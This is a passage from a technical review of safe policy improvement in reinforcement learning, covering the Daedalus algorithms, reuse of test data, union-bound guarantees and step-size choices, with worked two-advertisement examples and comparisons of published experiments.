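Thomas and colleagues also compared repeated updates with a single large batch. With 200 Mountain Car trajectories, one search followed by one test produced policies with an average performance of about 0.6, using either the t-test or the bootstrap. Daedalus used the same number of trajectories in four rounds of 50 and reached between 0.7 and 0.86. Thomas also found that repeated updates tended to do better in the gridworld for the same amount of data.

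They attribute this to the data that the improved policies collect. Each accepted policy generates trajectories that are more informative about even better policies, which tightens the lower bounds on those policies. The two-advertisement example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the current policy shows B on 20% of visits and the operator eventually wants to show it on 90%. The operator can test the 90% policy directly on the existing data, or first switch to a policy that shows B on 60% of visits and test the 90% policy on data from that one.

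| | Standard deviation of the weight, one visit per trajectory | Standard deviation of the weight, ten visits per trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| From 20% to 90% directly | 1.8 | 1,107 |
| From 20% to 60% | 1.0 | 32 |
| From 60% to 90% | 0.6 | 4.8 |

With ten visits per trajectory, testing the final policy on the original data would be impractical. The operator would need far less data by going through the intermediate policy. The data requirement grows roughly with the square of the standard deviation, so moving directly to the final policy would take tens of thousands of times as much data as the second step, from the intermediate policy to the final one.

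When each trajectory is a single visit, jumping directly to the final policy needs less data. Suppose the test uses the empirical Bernstein bound at 5%, the floor is 3.6%, and the observed click rates exactly match the true ones. The final policy would then pass after about 7,200 test visits under the original policy. The intermediate policy would need about 9,600 because it is only slightly better than the floor, and the final policy would then need another 2,400, for a total of about 12,000. So collecting data with improved policies helps most when trajectories are long.

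The Mountain Car comparison also favors repeated updates because the single batch had one test at 5%, while Daedalus had four, which gave it a lifetime ceiling of 20%. To match the single batch, each of the four tests would have to run at 1.25%, which for the t-test takes about 1.9 times as much data. Thomas and colleagues didn't try this, so it isn't clear how much of the advantage would remain.

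All of these experiments used Daedalus2, a variant that keeps its test data even after an acceptance, which introduces a small bias. Its fourth test could use 160 trajectories, as many as the single batch had for its one test. The original Daedalus, which is the version that the safety proof covers, would have gone back to 40 after each acceptance, so its bounds would have been looser.

Cohen, Yu and Wright (2018) point out in *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement* that new data is most informative about policies similar to the one that collected it. Estimates for these policies vary less, so these policies are more likely to pass the test, and the algorithm may miss a much better policy that works differently. To avoid this, the researchers accept several different policies in each round and divide the next batch equally among them.

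They compared this method with a close relative of Daedalus2 on a four-by-four gridworld that allowed diagonal moves. Both methods used 40 trajectories per round and δ = 5%. The Daedalus2-like method needed 22 rounds on average before it accepted an optimal policy, and in 5 of 50 runs it never did. The method with several policies succeeded in every run and needed 16 rounds, which amounts to 240 fewer trajectories.

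This speed comes with a weaker guarantee for each round. To test several candidates at once, Cohen and colleagues limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of bad policies among those that pass. When many candidates are good, this share can stay below 5% even if the chance of accepting at least one bad policy is much higher. The lifetime ceiling was useless even for the Daedalus2-like method, because 22 tests at 5% each add up to 110%.

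*Iterative Batch Reinforcement Learning via Safe Diversified Model-based Policy Search* (Najib, Depeweg and Swazinna, 2024) applies a similar idea to industrial control. After each deployment, the method adds the new data to the old and trains a new set of policies that are deliberately different from one another. It keeps the policies within set limits or close to earlier behavior instead of using a safety test.

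A policy that almost always takes the same action also collects little data about the others. If it shows B on 99% of visits, its logs contain very little about A. Thomas warns that in a changing environment, Daedalus might settle on such a policy and then have too little data to justify a change when another action becomes better. In the experiments, where the environment did not change, Thomas and colleagues saw no such difficulty as the policies approached the optimal deterministic one.

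### Nobody seems to have varied β

Thomas and colleagues say that they didn't tune β and chose it only to limit the running time. They used a single value for each task in the gridworld and Mountain Car. In digital marketing, they increased β during the run so that the slow exact bound would have enough trajectories without too many time-consuming searches. Any effect of the larger batches therefore can't be separated from the effect of the better policies and additional data available by then. The experiments show that Daedalus2 works with these batch sizes, but they don't show whether half or twice the size would have worked better.

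No later study appears to have repeated the experiments with different values of β. Theocharous and colleagues report the marketing experiment with its original settings, and Cohen and colleagues used 40 trajectories in every round.

*Sample and Computationally Efficient Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2025) provides some evidence from learning without safety tests. It compares schedules with ten, six and four updates. The ten batches were equal in size, while the six doubled in size from one to the next and the four tripled. Fewer updates saved computing time, but with only four, the final performance was unstable. The paper's explanation for these differences is close to the one for Daedalus. Good data should make up most of the dataset by the later updates, and this is hard to achieve if too much data still comes from early, poor policies. With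 very few updates, the problem is instead that the algorithm has to absorb a great deal of new data at once.

*Safe Meta-Policy Design with Risk Control* (2026) uses a method other than Daedalus to choose when to update and how much of the allowed risk to use each time. Its schedules earned more than updates at regular intervals under the same estimated risk budget.

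## Should test data be kept for the next test or discarded?

Frequent testing increases the half-width mainly because each test uses only a small part of the data. The operator can avoid most of this increase by keeping old test data and adding every new batch to it. After k rounds, the test set is k times as large as one batch, and the half-width is about √k times smaller. With 100 tests on 1,000 fresh trajectories each, Hoeffding's inequality gave a half-width of 0.062. If the hundredth test could use all 100,000 trajectories at the same failure probability, its half-width would be 0.0062, only 1.6 times that of a single test with the whole budget.

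The factor of √k applies only if old trajectories are as informative as new ones, which requires the policies to be similar. Suppose the operator in the two-advertisement example has moved from showing B on 20% of visits to showing it on 60%, and now tests a candidate that shows it on 90%. The weighted returns from the first policy vary so much that averaging 8,000 old visits with 8,000 new ones gives about the same standard error as the new ones alone. *Reusing Trajectories in Policy Gradients Enables Fast Convergence* (Montenegro, Mansutti and colleagues, 2025) describes a common remedy, the balance heuristic, which divides the candidate's chance of producing a trajectory by the average chance under all the policies that collected data. With this method, the old visits reduce the standard error by 13%, compared with 29% if the two batches were equally informative.

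### Daedalus2

Daedalus keeps its test data after rejecting a candidate policy and discards it after accepting one. Thomas and colleagues recommend a variant, Daedalus2, that keeps the data in both cases. Daedalus2 also uses the test and training data together to estimate which accepted policy is best and should collect the next batch.

This makes new candidates depend on old test data.

1. The first test batch determines whether the first candidate passes.
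2. That result affects which policy collects the second batch.
3. Part of the second batch goes into the training set, where the algorithm searches for its second candidate.
4. The algorithm tests the second candidate on the first test batch again, along with the new test data.

Thomas compares this to forming a hypothesis from experimental data and then testing it on the same data.

The two-advertisement example shows how keeping test data can create a bias. Suppose the first candidate, which shows B on 60% of visits, is tested on 8,000 visits. It narrowly fails if every click rate in the data is exactly as expected. It passes if B gets about five more clicks than the expected 96, which happens about a third of the time. When it passes, B's click rate in the test data averages about 6.6%, although the true rate is 6%. Now suppose the algorithm proposes the 90% candidate only if the first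 one passed. This candidate's click rate, estimated from the old data, will average 6.3%, although the true rate is 5.7%. Adding 8,000 new visits halves the error to 0.3 percentage points.

Thomas gives two reasons for accepting such a bias. The old test data influence the next candidate mainly through a single yes-or-no result, so the bias is probably small. The exact bound is also very conservative, which Thomas expects to far outweigh the bias. In the example, the exact bound for the second test has a half-width of 1.1 percentage points, almost four times the bias. But the t-test's half-width is only 0.5 points, so the bias takes up more than half of its safety margin. The second reason is therefore much weaker for the t-test and the bootstrap, the two methods that made Daedalus2 learn fastest.

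Until the first policy change, Daedalus2 with the exact bound is as safe as Daedalus, because the initial policy has collected all the data and no test result has affected what it collected. After that change, Daedalus2 has no lifetime guarantee, because the proof no longer limits the failure probability to δ for each update or to kδ for k updates. The published experiments used Daedalus2, so the previous section's lifetime ceilings for them strictly hold only until the first policy change. The low error rates in those experiments suggest that the bias from reusing test data did little harm, but Thomas and colleagues did not run the original Daedalus for comparison.

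### How much harm can reuse do?

Reuse does the most harm when an algorithm chooses a policy and evaluates it on the same trajectories. Ying, Hao and colleagues (2022) prove in *On the Reuse Bias in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* that the estimated return is then too high on average. Under mild conditions, this is true even after one small step in the direction that seems to improve the policy. For any number of trajectories, there are environments where the expected estimate is as large as you like and the true return is close to zero.

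Montenegro and colleagues find the same kind of bias when a learning algorithm uses old trajectories to decide how to change its current policy. They control it by limiting the error for a whole range of policies at once, instead of only for the one the algorithm reaches. To get within ε of a point where small changes no longer help, the algorithm then needs a number of trajectories that grows roughly as 1/ε with reuse, compared with 1/ε² without it. But this result is about the speed of learning and doesn't guarantee that any particular policy stays above a floor.

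Daedalus2 is far from the worst case, because it searches for candidates only in the training data. But pass-or-fail results alone can mislead if someone exploits them. In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) simulated a developer who proposed 50 changes to a prediction model and tested them all on the same 100 observations. The starting model was already the best possible one, so every change was bad. The developer learned only whether each change passed, and when one did, kept making changes in the same direction. With every test at the 10% level, at least one bad change passed in 75% of the 400 runs. After the last test, the procedure indicated that the model's accuracy score had risen by at least 0.02, but on average it had fallen by 0.025. Reuse isn't the only cause, since 50 tests at that level would let through many bad changes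 even on fresh data.

*Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak, Jordan and colleagues, 2020) reuses test data in a method for environments that change gradually. Its algorithm, SPIN, uses importance sampling to estimate how well a policy would have done at each point in the past. It then fits a curve to these estimates and extends it into the near future. A candidate policy passes if the lower bound on its predicted performance is above the upper bound for the existing safe policy.

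Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that each test should ideally use new data, but they consider this too wasteful. SPIN instead adds part of every batch, usually half, to a test set that it never empties. Batches in their experiments had only two to eight trajectories, so with half of each set aside for testing, a test on new data alone would have had to fit its curve to one to four points.

SPIN was tested on a simulated recommender system whose users' interests change at different speeds, and compared with a similar method that assumes a stationary environment. The target was a violation rate of at most 5%, where a violation means using a policy that is worse than the safe one.

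| Speed of change | 0 (stationary) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 0.0% | 4.7% | 6.4% | 6.6% |
| Method that assumes stationarity | 0.0% | 19.8% | 15.3% | 11.9% |

Chandak and colleagues conclude that the error from reusing test data can be negligible next to the error from wrongly assuming stationarity. The results are consistent with this, and SPIN's rate of zero in the stationary environment is a good sign. But the researchers report no version of SPIN that uses fresh data for each test, so they did not measure the reuse error by itself. SPIN's rates of 6.4% and 6.6% could come from reuse, from its approximate bounds or from a poorly fitting curve. These rates are also not lifetime failure probabilities.

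### Paying for reuse with a smaller failure probability

*Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) describes how developers can keep the same labelled test data for each new version of a model and still have a lifetime guarantee. The method requires that the test set is fixed in advance and that the developer learns only whether each version passed.

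The first version doesn't depend on any test result. The second can depend on whether the first passed, so there are two possible second versions, four possible third versions, and so on. Over K tests, this makes 2ᴷ − 1 possible versions, and each depends on the test data only through the passes and failures that lead to it. If the operator runs each test at δ/2ᴷ, the union bound covers all of these versions, so the chance that any bad one would pass is at most δ, whichever path the developer takes.

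For 20 tests and a budget of 5%, each test gets a failure probability of about 0.000005%. Meeting such a small probability takes fewer trajectories than it might seem, because the number required by Hoeffding's inequality depends on the probability only through its logarithm. To reach a half-width of ε, the operator needs L/(2ε²) trajectories in total, where L depends on whether the operator keeps or discards the test data.

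| | L | L for K = 20, δ = 5% | Trajectories for a half-width of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single test | ln(1/δ) | 3.0 | 599 |
| K tests on the same data, results withheld until the end | ln(K/δ) | 6.0 | 1,198 |
| K tests on the same data, pass or fail shown each time | K·ln 2 + ln(1/δ) | 16.9 | 3,372 |
| K tests on fresh batches | K·ln(K/δ) | 119.8 | 23,966 |

Reusing test data with pass-or-fail results takes about a seventh as much data as using fresh batches at equal precision. Each extra test still adds ln 2 to L, which requires 139 more trajectories in this example. With 100 tests on the same 100,000 trajectories, the half-width would be 0.019, compared with 0.062 for fresh batches. It would still be three times the 0.0062 that the operator would calculate by ignoring the dependence.

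Reusing test data requires a bound for which the amount of data needed grows only logarithmically as the allowed error probability shrinks. With Chebyshev's inequality, 20 tests on the same data would need about a million times as much data as one test, whereas 20 tests on fresh batches would need 400 times as much. The bootstrap is also unsuitable because it would require computing at least 21 million averages.

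Renggli and colleagues' sample sizes follow the same formula. They want to measure accuracy to within one percentage point, with a failure probability of 0.01%. Testing one version takes about 46,000 labelled examples. Testing 32 versions on the same set takes about 63,000 if the developer doesn't see the results and 156,955 if the developer sees whether each version passed. A fresh test set for each version would bring the total to about 2 million. If an error of five percentage points is acceptable, 6,279 examples are enough to test all 32 versions on the same set, even when the developer sees whether each one passed.

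They consider 30,000 to 60,000 labels for every 32 versions practical, since two to four engineers can label that many in a day. By that standard, 156,955 is too many. Measuring how much more accurate a new version is than the old one takes even more, about 642,000 labels at the same precision. They reduce this to 67,000 by requiring that a new version change at most 10% of the old one's predictions. The difference in accuracy between two such similar versions varies little from example to example, which allows them to use a sharper inequality.

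### Renewing the test set after an acceptance

ease.ml/ci also has a cheaper option, which is to request a new test set as soon as a version passes. While a test set is in use, the developer has seen only failures on it. Only one history is therefore possible, with one version for each test, and K tests need only L = ln(K/δ). Daedalus does the same thing when it empties its test set after an acceptance, which is why its ceiling of kδ holds even though it reuses data after rejections.

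For a lifetime guarantee, the tests on all the test sets must share one budget. With 20 tests in total and a budget of 5%, each full test set has an L of 6.0. One renewal brings the total to 12.0, less than the 16.9 for keeping a single test set. Two renewals bring it to 18.0, slightly more than keeping the test set. Renewal is best for operators whose candidates rarely pass, and Renggli and colleagues also suggest it for tests that are hard to pass.

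An operator who keeps the test set can also use less data if acceptances are rare. *Certified Long-Horizon Code Agent Evolution via Validation-Gated Skill Optimization* (2026) counts only the histories that could lead to a given acceptance. In 20 tests, there are 20 ways to reach the first acceptance, 190 to reach the second and 1,140 to reach the third. If the operator decides in advance to stop after three acceptances, the union bound covers only 1,350 possible candidates instead of about a million, which lowers L from 16.9 to 10.2.

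Feng and colleagues save data by passing on a change's share of the allowed failure probability to later tests when the change passes. They simulated 15 tests on the same 800 observations, with mostly good changes. Splitting the failure probability equally over all possible histories led to two approvals on average, and passing on the shares raised this to 4.5. Two other methods that also account for how similar the versions are led to 5 and 5.5.

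*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) applies the same kind of counting to AI agents that test changes to themselves on one benchmark. It notes that reusing real benchmarks often causes less overfitting than worst-case theory predicts. This supports Thomas's expectation that the bias will be small, but doesn't prove it.

### When earlier tests affect what data exists

In ease.ml/ci, the test examples are the same whatever the developer does. In Daedalus2, only the first batch exists before the first test, and the result of that test affects which policy collects the second. If B does well by chance in the first batch, the second batch may come from a policy that shows B more often. Because the test set is not fixed in advance, the proof by Renggli and colleagues doesn't apply.

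We can extend the argument to a stricter version of Daedalus2. Suppose we had already collected the batches that the algorithm would receive under every possible history of passes and failures. Along any one history, the training data alone determine the candidates and the policies that collect the data. We can then reweight the test trajectories for each candidate without bias, as the bound requires. There are again fewer than 2ᴷ possible candidates, so running each test at δ/2ᴷ gives a lifetime guarantee.

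This works only if the test data are used for nothing but deciding pass or fail. The published Daedalus2 also uses them to choose which accepted policy to run, so the union bound would have to cover every such choice too. Even without that use, Daedalus2 wouldn't have this guarantee, because it runs each test at the full δ.

Collecting fresh data avoids these complications. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) fixes each candidate before collecting a new sample to test it on, so an ordinary union bound over the candidates is enough. *PACE* (2026) objects that self-improving agents rarely have a steady supply of new labelled data. This matters less for an advertising system, where every visitor provides a new trajectory. Its operator can discard old test data without paying anyone to label more, but has to wait longer before the next candidate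 can pass.

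## How large a policy change should each update propose?

A small change to a policy brings a small gain, which is hard to tell from no gain. A large change makes the weights noisy, and it may help less than a moderate change in the same direction, or even do harm. In the two-advertisement example, a candidate that shows B on 21% of visits instead of 20% would raise the click rate from 3.6% to 3.63%. If each visit is a trajectory and the floor is 3.6%, a t-test at 5% needs about a million visits to confirm this gain. For a candidate that shows B on 60% of visits, about 2,100 visits are enough. But when each trajectory contains ten visits, a change that large already makes the weights very noisy.

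### Dividing one gain into several steps

Suppose the operator wants a total gain of G, reaches it in K equal steps and collects a fresh batch for each test. In a simple model, a batch of n trajectories gives a half-width of s√(2L/n). Here s is the standard deviation of whatever the test averages, and L is a logarithm of the failure probability, which changes so slowly that we can treat it as constant. A candidate that is better than the floor by g passes once the half-width has shrunk to g, which takes

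n = 2Ls²/g²

trajectories. The total over all K tests depends on where the floor is and on what the test measures.

If a total gain G is split equally across K updates and the floor moves up to the performance of each accepted policy, each candidate is only G/K above the floor. Each test therefore takes K² times as much data as one test of the whole gain, so all K tests together take K³ times as much.

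If the floor stays at the initial policy's performance, later candidates pass more easily because they are further above it. When a total gain G is split into K equal updates, candidate k is k·G/K above the floor, so its test needs K²/k² times as much data as one test of the whole gain. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … approaches 1.64, so for large K all the tests together need about 1.6K² times as much data as that single test.

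The operator can also keep the moving floor but estimate the difference between the two policies directly. Each trajectory from the current policy contributes its return multiplied by its weight minus 1. If the two policies are identical, every weight is 1 and the estimate is exactly zero. For small steps, halving the step halves both s and g, so the batch for each test stays the same size and the total grows only as K.

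The next table shows these totals for a gain that a single step could confirm with 1,000 trajectories.

| Steps | Moving floor, candidate measured alone | Fixed floor | Moving floor, difference measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 8,000 | 5,000 | 2,000 |
| 5 | 125,000 | 37,000 | 5,000 |
| 10 | 1,000,000 | 155,000 | 10,000 |

Measuring the difference greatly reduces the data needed to confirm a tiny step. In the two-advertisement example with one visit per trajectory, confirming the step from 20% to 21% takes about 1,000 visits instead of a million. Confirming the step from 20% to 60% also takes about 1,000 visits, because the noise and the gain grow in proportion.

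A fixed floor requires less data because it gives a weaker guarantee. Once the system earns 5.7%, a policy that earns only 3.7% would still pass as safe under a floor of 3.6%. Thomas and colleagues mention that the user could raise the floor to the estimated performance of the best or the latest policy, but they keep it fixed in their experiments. They consider a fixed floor suitable for persuading the owner of an existing system to let an algorithm tune it, since the owner mainly wants to know that performance won't fall below its current level.

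### Why one giant step is not the answer

In all three columns of that table, a single step does best. This result is wrong for long trajectories because the model assumes that the noise stays constant or grows only in proportion to the step. The weights multiply over the decisions in a trajectory, so for large steps their variance grows much faster than that.

We can see this by calculating the actual variances for trajectories of ten visits. The operator wants to go from showing B on 20% of visits to showing it on 90% in equal steps, and tests each step with a t-test at the 5% level. The table gives the total number of test trajectories.

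| Steps | Moving floor, candidate measured alone | Fixed floor | Moving floor, difference measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69 million | 69 million | 69 million |
| 2 | 73,000 | 63,000 | 72,000 |
| 3 | 15,000 | 8,900 | 14,000 |
| 4 | 11,700 | 4,700 | 9,500 |
| 5 | 13,000 | 3,900 | 8,800 |
| 7 | 20,000 | 4,200 | 9,600 |
| 14 | 96,000 | 9,300 | 15,600 |

Four or five steps are best in every column. Noisy weights dominate with fewer steps, and small gains dominate with more. Going from 7 to 14 steps multiplies the totals by 4.7, 2.2 and 1.6. The simple model predicts larger factors of 8, 4 and 2, but these apply only to even smaller steps.

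The top rows are probably too optimistic, because the t-test needs very large batches when the weights have such long tails. The table also assumes that the learning algorithm always proposes the right candidate. Dividing a 5% failure budget among the tests would roughly double the lowest totals but would not change the best number of steps.

As a rule of thumb, the best step size gives the weights a standard deviation of about 1.2 when the test measures the difference. When the test measures the candidate alone, the best standard deviation is about 1.9 with a moving floor and 1.3 with a fixed one. These values assume that all K steps change the policy equally, so that the mean squared weight is about eˣ, where x shrinks as 1/K². For a test of the difference, the total data is then proportional to K³(eˣ − 1), which is lowest at x = 0.87. In the five-step plan above, the standard deviations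 lie between 1.1 and 1.5. An operator can estimate the standard deviation from the training data before using up a test, because it depends only on how often the two policies choose each recorded action. For policy gradients, the operator can choose the step size and batch size jointly.

### Mixing the new policy with the old one

In *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, Kakade and Langford (2002) introduced a simple way to limit step size as part of conservative policy iteration. At each decision, the system follows the new policy with a small probability α and the old one otherwise.

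A small α makes the effect of the change predictable, because most trajectories then contain at most one decision by the new policy, and data from the old policy show what such isolated changes are worth. *Safe Policy Iteration*, a later extension of the method, gives the general reason, which is that value estimates made for one policy remain good for a similar policy because the two lead to similar situations.

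A worst-case calculation shows how small α has to be. Let A be the sum, over the T decisions in a trajectory, of what the system would gain by handing that one decision to the new policy. For returns between 0 and 1, the mixture's gain is at least

αA − T(T − 1)α².

The subtracted term covers the worst case for trajectories with two or more changed decisions, since those changes could interact. The guaranteed gain is largest at α = A/(2T(T − 1)), where it equals A²/(4T(T − 1)).

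For ten visits per trajectory and a new policy that always shows B, A is 0.024. The best α is then 0.00013, and the guaranteed gain is 0.0000016. Reaching the new policy at that rate would take more than 15,000 updates. In this example the visits don't interact, so the operator could safely set α to 1, but the worst-case bound doesn't account for that.

Each of those updates also needs data to determine whether A is positive. Zanette, Cheng and Agarwal (2021) describe this as a general weakness of methods that learn in small increments from the current policy's data. These methods need many updates and can't reuse old trajectories, so the amount of data they need grows with the number of updates.

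This data requirement made conservative policy iteration impractical in Thomas and colleagues' gridworld. They point out that Kakade and Langford never meant it as a practical safety method. Kakade and Langford's analysis was meant to show how the method scales to larger problems, so it gives the number of trajectories partly in big-O notation, which leaves out constant factors.

In *Variance-reduced Conservative Policy Iteration*, Agarwal, Bullins and Singh (2022) later reduced the number of samples needed from on the order of 1/ε⁴ to 1/ε³, where ε is the allowed distance from a point that no small change can improve. Making ε ten times smaller then multiplies the data needed by 1,000 instead of 10,000. But according to *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025), neither the original method nor its safe extension has a version for function approximation, such as neural networks,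 that guarantees improvement at every step.

### How Daedalus chooses its first step

Thomas and colleagues use the same kind of mixture but choose α from the data. Their candidate follows some new policy with probability α and the initial policy with probability 1 − α. With α = 0.5, an action that the initial policy takes with probability 0.4 has a probability between 0.2 (if the new policy never takes it) and 0.7 (if the new policy always takes it) under the candidate.

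The mixture also limits the weights. For this action, the largest possible weight falls from 2.5 to 1.75. Over ten such decisions, the largest weight of a trajectory falls from about 9,500 to 270.

Overfitting is a second reason to limit the step. With few training trajectories, an unrestricted search tends to find a policy that looks excellent on those trajectories but fails the safety test. Daedalus therefore picks α by cross-validation, using only the training set.

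1. Divide the training trajectories into up to 20 parts.
2. For a given α, leave out one part and search the rest for the best mixture.
3. Predict from the part left out how that mixture would do in the safety test. If its predicted lower bound reaches the floor, its score is its estimated performance. Otherwise its score is the predicted lower bound.
4. Repeat this for every part and average the scores.
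5. Choose the α with the highest average, and search the whole training set for the candidate with that α.

This takes computing time but uses up no failure probability, because it doesn't use the test data and only one candidate is tested. A poor choice of α can delay an improvement but can't weaken the guarantee.

This method lowered the data requirement in the single-batch Mountain Car experiment from 900 trajectories to 400. That saving is larger than the extra data needed for a lifetime guarantee over the 18 tests in the published runs. But Thomas and colleagues mention the figure of 400 only in passing and don't show the results.

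In the repeated runs, Daedalus used cross-validation only until it accepted its first policy. After that, only the predicted test result limited the step. Thomas and colleagues also tried cross-validation for entire runs, but it made the runs much slower without improving the policies much. The small improvement makes sense if overfitting was the main danger, since the training set keeps growing. Because cross-validation stopped after the first accepted policy, α always measured the distance from the initial policy.

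### Testing several step sizes on the same data

Liu and Xiong (2026), in *Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration*, use the test to choose among several step sizes. Their policy is an orchestrator, which works through a task by selecting which language model or tool to call next and what that model or tool may read. One round of their algorithm, IAPO, has four steps.

1. Collect training trajectories with the current policy, and fit one candidate for each step size η. A candidate can multiply the probability of any action by a factor between 1 − η and 1 + η.
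2. Collect fresh validation trajectories, again with the current policy.
3. From these same trajectories, compute a lower bound on each candidate's gain over the current policy.
4. Install the candidate with the highest bound if that bound is positive. Otherwise keep the current policy and stop.

The floor therefore moves with the current policy, and the test measures the difference. With m step sizes and ℓ = ln(8m/δ), the half-width is

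σ√(2ℓ/n) + 14Bℓ/(3(n − 1)),

where σ is the standard deviation of the estimated gain per trajectory and B is a limit on how large that estimate can be. For T decisions, B is proportional to (1 + η)ᵀ − 1. When η is small, this is close to Tη and shrinks with the step, which is why small steps stay affordable. With five decisions, it is 2.1 for η = 0.25, 6.6 for η = 0.5 and 31 for η = 1, so a step four times as large makes B 15 times as large.

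IAPO computes a second bound from an estimate that includes only the effects of single decisions and pairs of decisions, and uses whichever bound is higher. This estimate has less extreme values, but the algorithm must subtract the largest possible effect of everything the estimate leaves out. For five decisions, that correction is 0.02, 0.18 and 1.6 at the three step sizes. The task reward is at most 1, so this bound is of little use for the largest step.

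Testing several step sizes on the same batch takes little extra validation data. With δ = 5%, ℓ rises from 5.1 for one step size to 6.2 for three and 7.4 for ten, so three sizes need at most about 22% more data than one, and ten need about 45% more. Separate batches for three sizes would take more than three times as much data as one. The extra 22% is worth collecting because the wrong number of steps in the ten-visit example can multiply the data requirement several times over.

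For a lifetime guarantee, Liu and Xiong halve the allowed failure probability each round, so later rounds need more data than necessary. Round 20 would need about 2.9 times as much data as round 1, compared with 1.8 times if the allowed probability in round k were δ/(k(k + 1)), the schedule Wu and colleagues use.

Liu and Xiong checked the method on small artificial tasks where they could calculate every gain exactly. In one task, which has two decisions that partly duplicate each other, the full step overshoots. A step of size s gains 0.032s − 0.0256s², so the full step gains 0.0064 and half of it gains 0.0096. In another task, with six decisions, the full step was best and gained 0.356. The algorithm accepted it under the importance sampling bound once the batch reached 4,096 trajectories. With the other bound alone, the algorithm accepted only a smaller step, which gained 0.087.

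In 6,000 validation runs on these tasks, the algorithm never accepted a harmful candidate. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because harmful candidates were hard to produce. In one of the three tasks, no step is harmful, whatever its size, and in the task with duplicate decisions, only steps in the wrong direction are harmful.

Liu and Xiong also ran IAPO on five mathematics, reading and programming benchmarks, with step sizes of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. They added three "leaps", which are fixed plans that can be very far from the current policy. All 42 runs installed a new policy. Liu and Xiong list the plans installed by 22 of these runs, and all are fixed sequences of calls. A limited step can at most double the probability of an action, so it can't turn the random starting policy into a fixed plan. The benchmark results, such as 81% on one programming benchmark against 71% for the strongest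 competing system, therefore come largely from leaps and provide little evidence about the best step size.

The leaps also needed a different kind of test, because reweighting fails for a plan that the current policy almost never follows by chance. Liu and Xiong ran each leap 4,000 times on the same problems as the current policy and compared the returns in pairs. In one programming run, the leaps used about 107 million of the 170 million tokens. Such trials do no harm on benchmark problems, but on a live advertising system they would expose thousands of visitors to a policy that has not yet passed a test, which the safety test is meant to prevent. Each run had only one round, so the experiments didn't test the lifetime guarantee.

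### A moving floor with an uncertain height

The ten-visit table assumed that the operator knows the current policy's performance exactly. In practice the operator has to estimate it and can get it wrong. Hu, Yan and colleagues (2024) face this problem with a simulated self-driving car in *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability*.

Their planner collects 39 trajectories per round with the current policy and uses a third of them for training and the rest for testing. It trains candidates with a method based on proximal policy optimization (PPO), which discourages large policy changes, here by removing the incentive to change an action's probability by more than 20%. The planner installs a candidate if the bootstrap lower bound on the candidate's return, at 90% confidence, is above the current policy's average return in the same test data. After an acceptance, it discards all data. After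 a rejection, it keeps the data and continues training from the rejected candidate, so the proposed step can grow from round to round.

In the simulations, final returns were 45% higher than with ordinary PPO when a truck suddenly cut in, 108% higher when the car in front braked hard and 64% higher in congested freeway traffic. They also rose more steadily. When Hu and colleagues compared confidence levels of 70%, 80% and 90%, the higher levels led to fewer updates and steadier improvement.

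The bound accounts for uncertainty about the candidate but treats the estimate for the current policy as exact. If the current policy's returns in the test data happen to fall below its true average, the floor is too low. Using the same trajectories for both estimates helps, because chance errors then tend to go in the same direction. With shared trajectories and large batches, the error rate for a candidate exactly as good as the current policy exceeds the intended 10% only if the current policy's returns have more than twice the variance of the candidate's.

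A small example shows how badly the test can then go wrong. Hu and colleagues scale returns to lie between −1 and 1. Suppose one action always returns −0.01 and another returns −1 or 1 with equal probability. The current policy picks each action half the time, so its performance is −0.005. The candidate always picks the steady action and performs slightly worse, at −0.01. Its lower bound is almost exact, but the current policy's average over 26 test trajectories has a standard deviation of 0.14, so the candidate passes about 44% of the time. Something similar could happen in driving if a slower policy avoids rare crashes, because its returns would vary much less.

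For small steps, the same test is too cautious. The candidate's lower bound includes all the noise that the two policies share, even though that noise cancels out in the difference between them. In this situation, a step from 20% to 21% needs a million visits instead of 1,000. A lower bound on the difference would solve both problems. Comparing the candidate's lower bound with an upper bound for the current policy would remove the extra errors, but would make small steps even harder to confirm.

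Hu and colleagues describe the improvement as monotonic, meaning that each policy is better than the last. Even with a correct floor, tests with a 10% error rate each would not guarantee this over a long sequence, because the union bound on the chance of at least one error reaches 100% after ten tests.

### Can a small enough step replace the test?

Some theorems guarantee improvement for any update that stays close to the current policy. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) counts a new policy as close if each action's probability is between 2 − C and C times its current value, where C is between 1 and 2. With C = 1.2, an action's probability can change by at most a fifth of its current value.

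They motivate this limit with an agent that can't tell two situations apart. A rarely used action earns 2 in the common situation and loses 2/ε in the other, which occurs with probability ε. If ε is 1%, the loss is 200, and always taking the action would earn −0.02 on average. If the current policy takes the action in one of every 1,000 trajectories, then 10,000 trajectories contain about ten tries, with a 90% chance that none happened in the rare situation. In that case, the action appears to always earn 2, and a large step toward it would make the policy worse.

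Their first theorem states that performance never falls and eventually reaches the optimum if each update picks the best policy in the neighborhood, judged by how much better each action is than the current policy's average. The theorem assumes finitely many situations and actions, and exact knowledge of how good each action is. Exact knowledge leaves no sampling error, so the theorem involves no failure probability and gives no batch size. An operator who estimates the value of each action from data still needs a test.

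Another theorem covers agents that learn a model of their environment and plan with it. The real improvement is at least the improvement that the model predicts, minus an error term that grows with the step. If D is the largest factor by which the update raises any action's probability, and γ is the discount factor, which determines how much future rewards count, the error term is proportional to

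1/(1/D − γ) + 1/(1 − γ).

This requires D to be below 1/γ. With γ = 0.99, no action's probability can rise by more than about 1% of its current value. A rise of 0.5% makes the error term 1.5 times as large as it is with no change, and a rise of 0.9% makes it five times as large. These are far smaller steps than the 20% that Hu and colleagues' planner allows. The theorem uses the model's true average error, which the operator would have to estimate. Delgrange and colleagues add a version with confidence bounds, but only for learning from a fixed set of data.

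Like PPO, their practical algorithm removes the incentive to leave the neighborhood but doesn't strictly prevent it. On 57 Atari games with added randomness, it did better overall than both PPO and a similar method that also learns a model. This comparison measures how well the agents learned to play, not how many updates made a policy worse.

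## Which batch size gives the most guaranteed improvement per trajectory?

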